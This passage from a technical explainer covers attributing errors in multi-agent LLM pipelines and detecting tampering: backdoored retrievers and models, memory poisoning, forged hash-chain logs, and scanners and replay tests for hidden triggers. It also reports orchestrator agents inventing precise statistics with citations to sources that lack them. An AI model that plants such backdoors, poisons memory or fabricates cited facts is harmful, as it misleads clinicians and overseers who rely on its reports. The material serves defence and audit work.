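3. **Remove uncited passages.** If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. **Find the sentence's citations.** If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. **Compare the citations.** The code keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise, the sentence passes.

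Write S for the set of supporting passages, C(p) for the citations of a passage p, and C(s) for those of the sentence s. The passages kept in step 5 are

{p ∈ S : C(p) ≠ ∅ and C(p) ⊆ C(s)}

Only a hallucination is a failure of fidelity. The other three types are citation errors, and the sentence may match the agent's inputs perfectly.

The procedure agreed with human labels on 76% of only 50 sentences, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The procedure and the annotators chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences, which matters because the trace follows those passages from agent to agent. If each verdict independently had a 76% chance of being right, all three verdicts in a three-agent trace would be right only about 44% of the time (0.76³). That estimate is probably too pessimistic for simple pass-or-fail verdicts, because the human comparison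 used six labels.

### Which agents made the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that had any of the errors above or, for extracted snippets, were missing context.

| Agent | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
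| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Reporter (drafts the report) | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

In each system, copying or summarising a single page caused the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's summaries covered all the pages found for a query, which may be why they failed much more often than the single-page summaries in the other two systems.

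In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, and about 56% of its sampled sentences contained a claim its inputs didn't fully support. Only 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes were hallucinations. The researcher ran on a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2. The difference may therefore reflect the models more than the agents' places in the chain, but nobody swapped the models to test this.

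### Tracing errors back from the final report

An agent's mistake matters to the reader only if it reaches the final report. To trace these errors, Hirsch and colleagues start from the end:

1. Find each sentence in the final report that needs a citation but isn't supported by the documents it cites.
2. Run the five-step test on the agent that wrote the sentence. If the test finds an error, blame that agent and stop.
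3. If the sentence passes, go to the agents that wrote its supporting passages and test the sentences containing them.
4. Continue until an agent fails or the trace reaches a raw document.

According to the trace, AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 200 errors (84.7%), the researcher 35 (14.8%) and the searcher almost none (0.4%). Only about 31% of these errors were hallucinations, so the orchestrator's share mostly reflects lost or incomplete citations. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors and the reporter 47.4%. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced all the errors, and 95% of them were hallucinations. The orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

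AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences but received little of the blame, partly because many of its notes never reached the final report. The trace also stops at the last agent to make a mistake, which reduces the researcher's share of the blame.

Suppose the compromised searcher changes 6.1 to 5.1, and the orchestrator repeats 5.1 without citing a source. The trace flags the orchestrator for uncited output and stops before reaching the searcher. That result is useful to a developer who wants better citations, but someone investigating possible tampering should continue to the raw source even after finding an error.

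*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines blame differently, assigning it to the earliest step whose correction would have made the whole run succeed. By that definition, the searcher is to blame even if the orchestrator left out the citation. But applying the definition directly means correcting a step and rerunning everything after it, which could take a lot of compute and might not give the same result twice.

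### Errors that later agents repeated accurately

The pattern in the potassium example also occurred in AI-Q, with no sign that anyone had tampered with it. In one run, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data through joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and cited the web addresses supplied with it, and the orchestrator then repeated it with the same citations. Both agents passed their local checks, and the reader saw an invented plan with links to real articles.

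In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for resizing a computing cluster on a schedule, including commands that weren't in the cited documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduled limits. That sentence was faithful to the researcher's notes, but it was harder to recognise as false because it left out the invented commands.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested two changes to AI-Q separately, each on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

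| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points without a noticeable loss of quality. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

The snippets would also help against a compromised researcher, because its own wording would no longer reach the orchestrator. The researcher could still choose which pages to cite and leave out the ones the attacker disliked. The instruction about citations would do little, since a compromised researcher can attach a real citation to a false claim.

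### VeriTrail follows one claim backwards

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), from Microsoft Research, represents the whole process as a graph that links each text to the texts produced from it. It splits the final output into claims and checks each claim against the texts used directly to produce that output, then against the texts those came from, and so on.

At each step, VeriTrail has a language model pick out relevant sentences by their ID numbers. It discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence. A second request then returns a verdict of fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If a claim ends up unsupported, VeriTrail finds the last step where it was still fully supported and attributes the error to the stage that supplied the evidence for that step.

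For the potassium answer, the researcher's notes and the searcher's report support the claim "potassium was 5.1", but the laboratory's payload doesn't. The last supporting evidence came from the searcher, so VeriTrail attributes the error to the searcher. It tests the same final claim at every stage, while Hirsch and colleagues' method tests the sentence that each agent wrote. VeriTrail also doesn't check whether agents carried citations forward, so a missing citation wouldn't end its trace early.

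Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from book summaries and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. VeriTrail can stop at the first verdict of "unsupported" or wait for three in a row, in case it missed some evidence. The table gives results for the news answers.

| Stopping rule | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
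| First unsupported verdict | 89.8% | 55.1% | 83.0% |
| Three in a row | 55.9% | 84.5% | 76.3% |

The best competing method, which retrieved passages similar to the claim, had a balanced accuracy of 74.0%. Someone who suspects tampering would probably prefer the first rule and accept the extra false alarms.

The human labels covered only whether the final claims were faithful. Different versions of VeriTrail mostly agreed on which stages introduced errors, but they could share the same mistakes, so its accuracy at identifying the stage where an error began is less certain than its accuracy at finding unsupported claims. For the book summaries, it placed 47% of the errors it traced in the second of three summarising stages, and a hospital that checked only the last agent would miss errors like these.

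### Errors that persist in memory and tools

If the searcher saves its incorrect value of 5.1 to shared memory, the error can also mislead agents in later sessions, just as it misled the agent that wrote the discharge letter. *BackdoorAgent* measured how often attacks succeeded when they entered through an agent's planning, memory or tools. The figures below are average success rates on question answering, coding and simulated driving.

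| Models | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Attacks through memory worked best for every model family except DeepSeek. The paper's summary describes the GPT figures as how often triggers persisted, but its results show that they are average attack success rates. They measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps or sessions the effect lasted. The memory attacks worked through what the agent retrieved, so the agent's own model could be untampered. If a compromised searcher saved a false report, later agents would be in much the same position.

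An agent under attack could still perform almost normally. In one coding test, a memory attack succeeded 88.3% of the time, while the agent's accuracy on the same tasks fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But the same attack reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy on question answering from 77.6% to 44.5%. In the driving tests, small changes could grow because each decision altered the situation the agent faced next.

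Correcting the searcher wouldn't remove the 5.1 it had already saved to memory. The hospital would have to find that entry and every report that relied on it.

### Records the agents can't change

To trace the false potassium value, the hospital would need a record of:

- each tool call and the payload exactly as the tool returned it
- everything each agent received and wrote, with links between the two
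- each time an agent wrote to or read from shared memory, and which agent it was
- the version of the model, adapter and system prompt that each agent used

Without the payload, investigators can't trace an error back to the raw source. Hirsch and colleagues, for example, couldn't test TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they didn't have the original documents. They also had to write separate software for each system to work out which text had gone to which agent.

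Neither the agents nor the harness, the software that runs them, should be able to edit these records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then made one harness write 28 false records protected by a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. All 28 passed verification, because a hash chain, like a signature, detects only changes made after a record is written.

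Records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls requested by the model from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected them and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

To solve this, the researchers kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A language model that read only the harness's record noticed about half of the alterations in a separate set.

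*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why signatures can't replace this second record. If an agent's signed log contains three emails but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account, the signatures on the three are still valid. Only the gateway's record reveals the fourth, and someone other than the agent might have sent it. For the potassium result, the laboratory system could keep its own record of what it sent, and a separate gateway could record the messages between agents.

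*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same operator controls the agents and the second record, an outsider still has to trust that operator. Someone with full access could rewrite an entire hash chain so that it verifies again. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends regularly storing the latest hash outside the system, so that a rewritten chain would not match it.

European law will require some of this logging, but not necessarily enough to trace an error to the agent that introduced it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event recording from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The requirement doesn't specify which records would be needed to answer a particular question or who should write them.

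A hospital may also have to delete patient data from its logs. *aiAuthZ* erases the stored content but keeps its hashes, so an investigator could still use the laboratory's own copy to confirm what the searcher had received. If the laboratory had deleted its copy too, the investigator couldn't tell from the hash alone whether the original value was 6.1 or 5.1.

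## Can a check tell tampering from ordinary error or a bad source?

A check can usually tell a bad source from a bad report if someone saved the payload and can verify the truth another way. Telling tampering from ordinary error is much harder, because a single wrong report looks the same either way. If a hospital traces a false potassium reading of 5.1 to its searcher agent, it knows which agent to repair but not whether anyone tampered with that agent.

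### Faithful reports of false data

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false tool results and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer. For the web search test, they chose a false answer to each of 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to match. For example, an agent asked to name the German chancellor found pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

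| Tool | False content | Adopted | Adopted when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent that summarises documents | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Numbers wrong by a factor of up to two, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still adopted the false answer about half the time on a subset of the web questions.

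A grounding check would probably pass these answers, because they match what the tool returned. It would fail an agent that ignored the search results and named the right chancellor from memory. The most useful answer would report the result and warn that it looks wrong, but in the web and code tests only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning.

In the code test, the written reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the runs where they adopted the false number, and it mentioned the correct number in 64–73%. Someone reading only the reasoning and the answer might suspect sabotage, since the model apparently had the right value and reported a different one. The saved payload shows a more innocent explanation, that the model accepted the number its tool returned.

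A model's record with one kind of bad source also doesn't predict how it will handle another. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five leading agents more than 11,000 times in environments with deceptive tools. Agents that resisted false search results were often more vulnerable to traps that sent them into endless loops, and vice versa.

### Bad retrieval and misleading tool output

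An answer can be wrong because the retriever picked the wrong documents, even if every document is accurate and the reporting model is untampered. The attack in *Backdoor in the Loop* altered only the retriever. Answers to questions containing the trigger scored 18.8–30.9 points lower on F1, a word-overlap score like ROUGE-1, than answers to the same questions without it. On ordinary questions, the altered retrievers stayed within 2 points of the originals, so a routine quality test would probably have missed the change.

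If an agent receives irrelevant pages and answers that it found nothing, its answer is faithful to what it received, so the retrieval log is a better place to look for tampering. In one version of the attack, the retriever returned the same document, about Pavia Cathedral, in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of triggered questions, whatever the agent asked. Anyone who read the log would find that odd. In the version that promoted irrelevant passages, the log might look less odd, but running the same queries through a different retriever over the same documents should show what was missing.

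A tool's wording can also mislead both the agent and the verifier. Jeffries describes a search tool that reported searching a document's full text when it had read only the first million characters. In one document, the search term first appeared 72 characters beyond that limit. An agent that reported no match would be wrong, even though its answer matched the tool's output.

Jeffries found that completing the wording made every verifier reject false answers it had previously accepted about search coverage and estimated page numbers, as it had for false totals. In total, 90 acceptances became rejections. Better wording helped much less when the tool's output contained a document number and the user needed a scan number. In that case, false acceptances fell only from 18 of 30 to 14.

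In a follow-up test, two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had written. The test varied the question the verifiers were asked and the facts available to them.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

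The verifiers needed to be given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct. Asking a second model to think harder about the same incomplete output would not have helped. The 0% figure comes from a small set of selected answers, so it isn't a general error rate.

To locate a fault, a hospital therefore needs to compare the payload with an independent record, such as the laboratory's own database or a repeat blood test, and also compare the report with the payload.

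| Payload and independent record | Report and payload | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No fault found, though the report may still omit or slant something |
| Disagree | Agree | The source, the tool, the retriever or the path to the model |
| Agree | Disagree | The model, its instructions or the path back to the user |
| Disagree | Disagree | Both, though the model may have corrected a bad payload from memory |

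### Averages hide a trigger

When the payload is right and the report is wrong, the hospital could compare the suspect model's error rate with that of an untampered copy. Suppose the copy misreports 15% of payloads and the suspect misreports 25%. By the same formula as for ordinary errors (80% chance of detection, 5% significance), the number of reports needed from each model is

n ≈ 7.85 × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 250

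A hospital could manage that. But suppose the suspect has a backdoor, and its error rate rises to 25% only when the trigger is present, which is in 1% of requests. Its average error rate is then

0.99 × 15% + 0.01 × 25% = 15.1%

The formula divides by the square of the difference, and the difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 0.1. The hospital would now need about 2 million reports from each model.

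| How the suspect behaves | Its average error rate | Reports needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% errors on every request | 25% | 250 |
| 25% errors when triggered, trigger in 10% of requests | 16% | 21,000 |
| 25% errors when triggered, trigger in 1% of requests | 15.1% | 2,000,000 |
| Misreports every triggered request, trigger in 1% of requests | 15.85% | 28,000 |

Even with 2 million reports, a difference of 0.1 points would be hard to interpret, since a busier ward could easily move the average by more than that.

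A tester who guesses the trigger can compare reports that contain it with reports that don't, and about 250 of each are again enough. Collecting 250 reports with the trigger from ordinary traffic would still require checking about 25,000. Testing many guesses raises the chance of a false alarm. With 40 guesses and a standard correction (dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 40), each group needs about 520 reports.

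### Checking every report

Comparing each report with its own payload works even if nobody knows the trigger. If the payload contains 6.1 and the report gives 5.1, the comparison reveals the mismatch, even if the trigger appears in only one request in a million. A verifier that catches 77% of unsupported claims should catch roughly the same share of the attacker's claims, if they are no harder to spot than ordinary mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory value but somewhat optimistic for slant.

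The check protects the doctor better than it helps an investigator. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 reports and 100 of them contain the trigger. At the rates above, about 1,510 reports would be wrong, and the attack would have caused only ten of those errors. The check could flag all 1,510, but its flags wouldn't show which ten came from the attack.

The direction of the errors may help distinguish tampering from ordinary error. An attacker alters reports for a purpose, so the changes should tend to favour one product, person or decision. Suppose 18 of 20 altered potassium values were lower than the laboratory's. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of 18 or more being low would be about 1 in 5,000. But an ordinary model might also tend to make results sound reassuring, so the hospital should run the same payloads through an untampered copy before drawing conclusions.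 An attacker with a single target may need only one false report, which would show no pattern.

### Swapping names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained summarisers to flatter a chosen name, also proposed a way to detect them. The tester inserts a candidate name into a set of test articles and measures how much the model's summaries change. An ordinary summariser's output should change by a similar amount for most names, while a tampered one's should change unusually strongly for the name it was trained to flatter.

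To measure the change, they convert each summary to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculate the distance between the two summaries of each article, and average the distances. If x is the average for one name and M is the median for all the names, the name's anomaly score is

score = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a name's average from M. The test flags any name that scores above 2.24. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights and doesn't have to know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else.

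The researchers tested the check on three models spun in different ways, all with "Twitter" as the trigger. The candidate triggers were the names of 40 large US companies. The check identified the trigger and all three models. "Facebook" also scored high on a spun model, probably because its meaning is close to that of "Twitter".

The main limitation is that the test depends on which names are in the list. If "Twitter" had not been among the 40, the test would have had to rely on luck with a similar name, such as "Facebook". Longer lists take more compute because the model has to summarise the whole test set again for each name. With 1,000 articles and 40 names, that is 41,000 summaries.

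False alarms are also a problem. If the scores of harmless names followed a normal distribution, about one in 80 would exceed 2.24 by chance, so a list of 40 would produce at least one false flag about 40% of the time. The tester should repeat the test on fresh articles for any flagged name. Some names also justify a different summary. A story about job cuts reads differently if the employer is a hospital rather than a bank, so an untampered model's summaries are a useful baseline.

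A tester could change details that should make no difference to the potassium assistant's report, such as the name of the hospital or the manufacturer of the patient's drug. The reports should then differ only in that name. Swapping names won't reveal a trigger that depends on meaning, such as one activated by any question about stopping a drug. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues examined a model's internals to try to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to such a trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

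### Replaying the same payload

After a report fails a check, the hospital can give the saved payload to another model and see whether that model makes the same mistake. The replay should also include the doctor's question, the system prompt and the date, since any of them could contain the trigger.

The best comparison for finding the cause is with a clean copy of the same model, obtained directly from its developer. Suppose the suspect model returns 5.1 in all five replays and the clean copy returns 6.1 in all five. If the two were equally prone to this error, a split that extreme would have a probability of about 0.008. Five replays of one suspicious payload can therefore be more informative than comparing averages over thousands of reports. If the clean copy also returns 5.1, the payload is probably just confusing.

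Replaying failures makes it easier to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in 1% of requests, a sample of 300 reports from ordinary traffic has a 95% chance of including it at least once. At a 15% error rate, about 45 of the 300 would be wrong by accident and perhaps three because of the backdoor. Replaying all 48 failures five times on each of the two models takes only 480 more runs, and the errors that keep recurring in the suspect model but not the other should be the ones the backdoor caused.

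This calculation assumes that the attack alters every triggered report, that the verifier detects the changes, and that the replay reproduces whatever set off the backdoor. An attack that raises the error rate only from 15% to 25% on triggered requests would be much harder to find, because its errors would rarely recur in five replays. A replay that starts partway through a run can also miss the decision that matters, as the Qwen upload attempt shows.

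Sometimes there is no clean copy, such as when the developer planted the behaviour or an adapter was the only version released. The hospital could then use a model from a different company for comparison. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model's disagreement as a sign of error when the right answer isn't known, but how well this worked depended heavily on which two models the researchers paired. Two untampered models also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different training or different readings of an ambiguous note. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to reread the payload, but weak evidence of tampering.

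### Planting documents with known content

A tester can also create the payload. For the potassium assistant, this could be a fictional patient's record with a result of 6.1 and a note to stop spironolactone, stored in a test copy of the laboratory system. The tester can then check the log to see whether the record reached the model. If it didn't, the fault is in the query, the tool or the retriever. If it did and the report gives 5.1, the fault is in the model, its instructions or the path its output takes back to the user.

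The planted content has to be believable, because ordinary models often drop content that isn't. In the web search test by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers but 36.9% of invented names and impossible values. When the false answer was the wrong kind of thing, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they adopted it 12.6% of the time. A tester who planted an impossible value, such as a potassium level of 600, could easily mistake an ordinary model that dropped it for a compromised one.

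A check works best when it uses facts the model can't already know. Agents were more likely to repeat planted content about fast-changing subjects than about fixed ones, and about papers published after their training than about earlier papers. A fictional patient has the same advantage because the model can't recall the right answer from training.

The tester should also deliver the planted data through the tool that normally supplies it. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the false numbers that came from a code tool, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in a message. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the agent had a tool at all, but the gap is large enough that a tester who pasted a test record into a chat window would learn little about how the assistant handles real tool results.

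The tester can improve the chance of including a trigger by taking real requests and changing only the patient's details, which keeps much of what ordinary users write.

### Scanning the weights

If the hospital has the model's files, it can look for a backdoor without waiting for a bad report. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

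1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data, using 510 different settings.
2. It picks out strings that recur in those fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model's internals and output.
4. It adds the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer departs from the one it would normally give. For a candidate string x, the score is

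L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the string, H is the unpredictability of the output (plus penalties for empty or repetitive text), and D is how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance these terms, and a low score is suspicious.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

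Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A model that misreports its sources has no fixed response, because each false report depends on the document. The fourth step would also need a different test. For the two attacks in the paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the triggered answers were, or how many security flaws the code contained. To look for misreporting, the scanner would probably have to add each suspicious string to a set of documents and run a grounding check on the resulting reports, which nobody seems to have tried.

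The first step can fail too. Microsoft's later Lazarus technique plants a backdoor without training, so there would be no backdoor training examples for the model to reproduce. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model they had trained to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than to a particular phrase.

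They propose comparing the suspect with a second model that they assume is clean. They train this reference model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run a wider set of prompts through both models and rank them by how far the internal activity differs:

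s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

Here hₗ is the model's activity at layer l for prompt x. The top-ranked prompts should be about subjects close to the trigger, even if none contains it. The researchers scored the ranking on a measure where 1 means the most relevant prompts all come first. For the Harry Potter model, a version of the method that compares only the direction of the activity scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order.

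This is promising for triggers based on meaning, but the researchers chose a few groups of the test prompts because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That may be true when the trigger is Harry Potter, but it is less certain when the trigger is one patient's name or an obscure drug.

Both methods examine the model before anyone relies on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes finding the trigger from detecting when a model is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments on backdoored models, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected impending misbehavior with an AUROC above 0.99. A hospital that can reach its model only through a company's online service can use neither approach. A scan of the weights also would not find a hidden instruction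 or a dishonest relay.

### Choosing a verifier

A verifier built on the same model as the reporter may share its mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then asked every model to judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70–90% of its own.

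Reading an image is harder than comparing two short texts, so the effect could be smaller for a potassium report. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even a verifier running on the same model can improve on the original work if it concentrates on one claim and looks up the evidence again, though a blind spot can remain if it never examines the claim.

Using a different model as the reviewer seems to help, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the difference itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may be the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better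 than Opus reviewing its own work.

Switching to a model from another company doesn't remove shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own company.

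More recent results suggest that leading models share errors to about the same extent whether or not the same company makes them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On one set of questions, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. It was 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight one.

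These correlations reduce the value of a vote. If n verifiers have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten small verifiers with a correlation of 0.21 provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with a correlation of 0.56, provided only as much as about 1.4. Adding small models to a group of leading ones increased the amount of independent evidence, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for those three leading models alone. These figures are for choosing the better response and may differ for grounding checks, which compare a claim against a payload. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and verdict-only models such as Jev, so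 a verifier that works differently isn't necessarily independent.

The case for using a different supplier's model as the checker is much stronger for tampering than for ordinary errors. If someone backdoors a model and the hospital uses it both to write reports and to check them, the verifier will read the same payload, including the trigger, with the same altered weights. The writer and verifier could then fail together when the trigger is present, even if their ordinary errors were unrelated. Two different models face a similar risk if they share a relay or hosting company. Two leading models from separate companies, reached by separate routes, may make many of the same ordinary errors, but an attacker would have to compromise both.

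A verifier can itself be compromised, so the hospital should occasionally test it with reports known to be false. For the potassium value, comparing the two numbers in code avoids this problem almost entirely.
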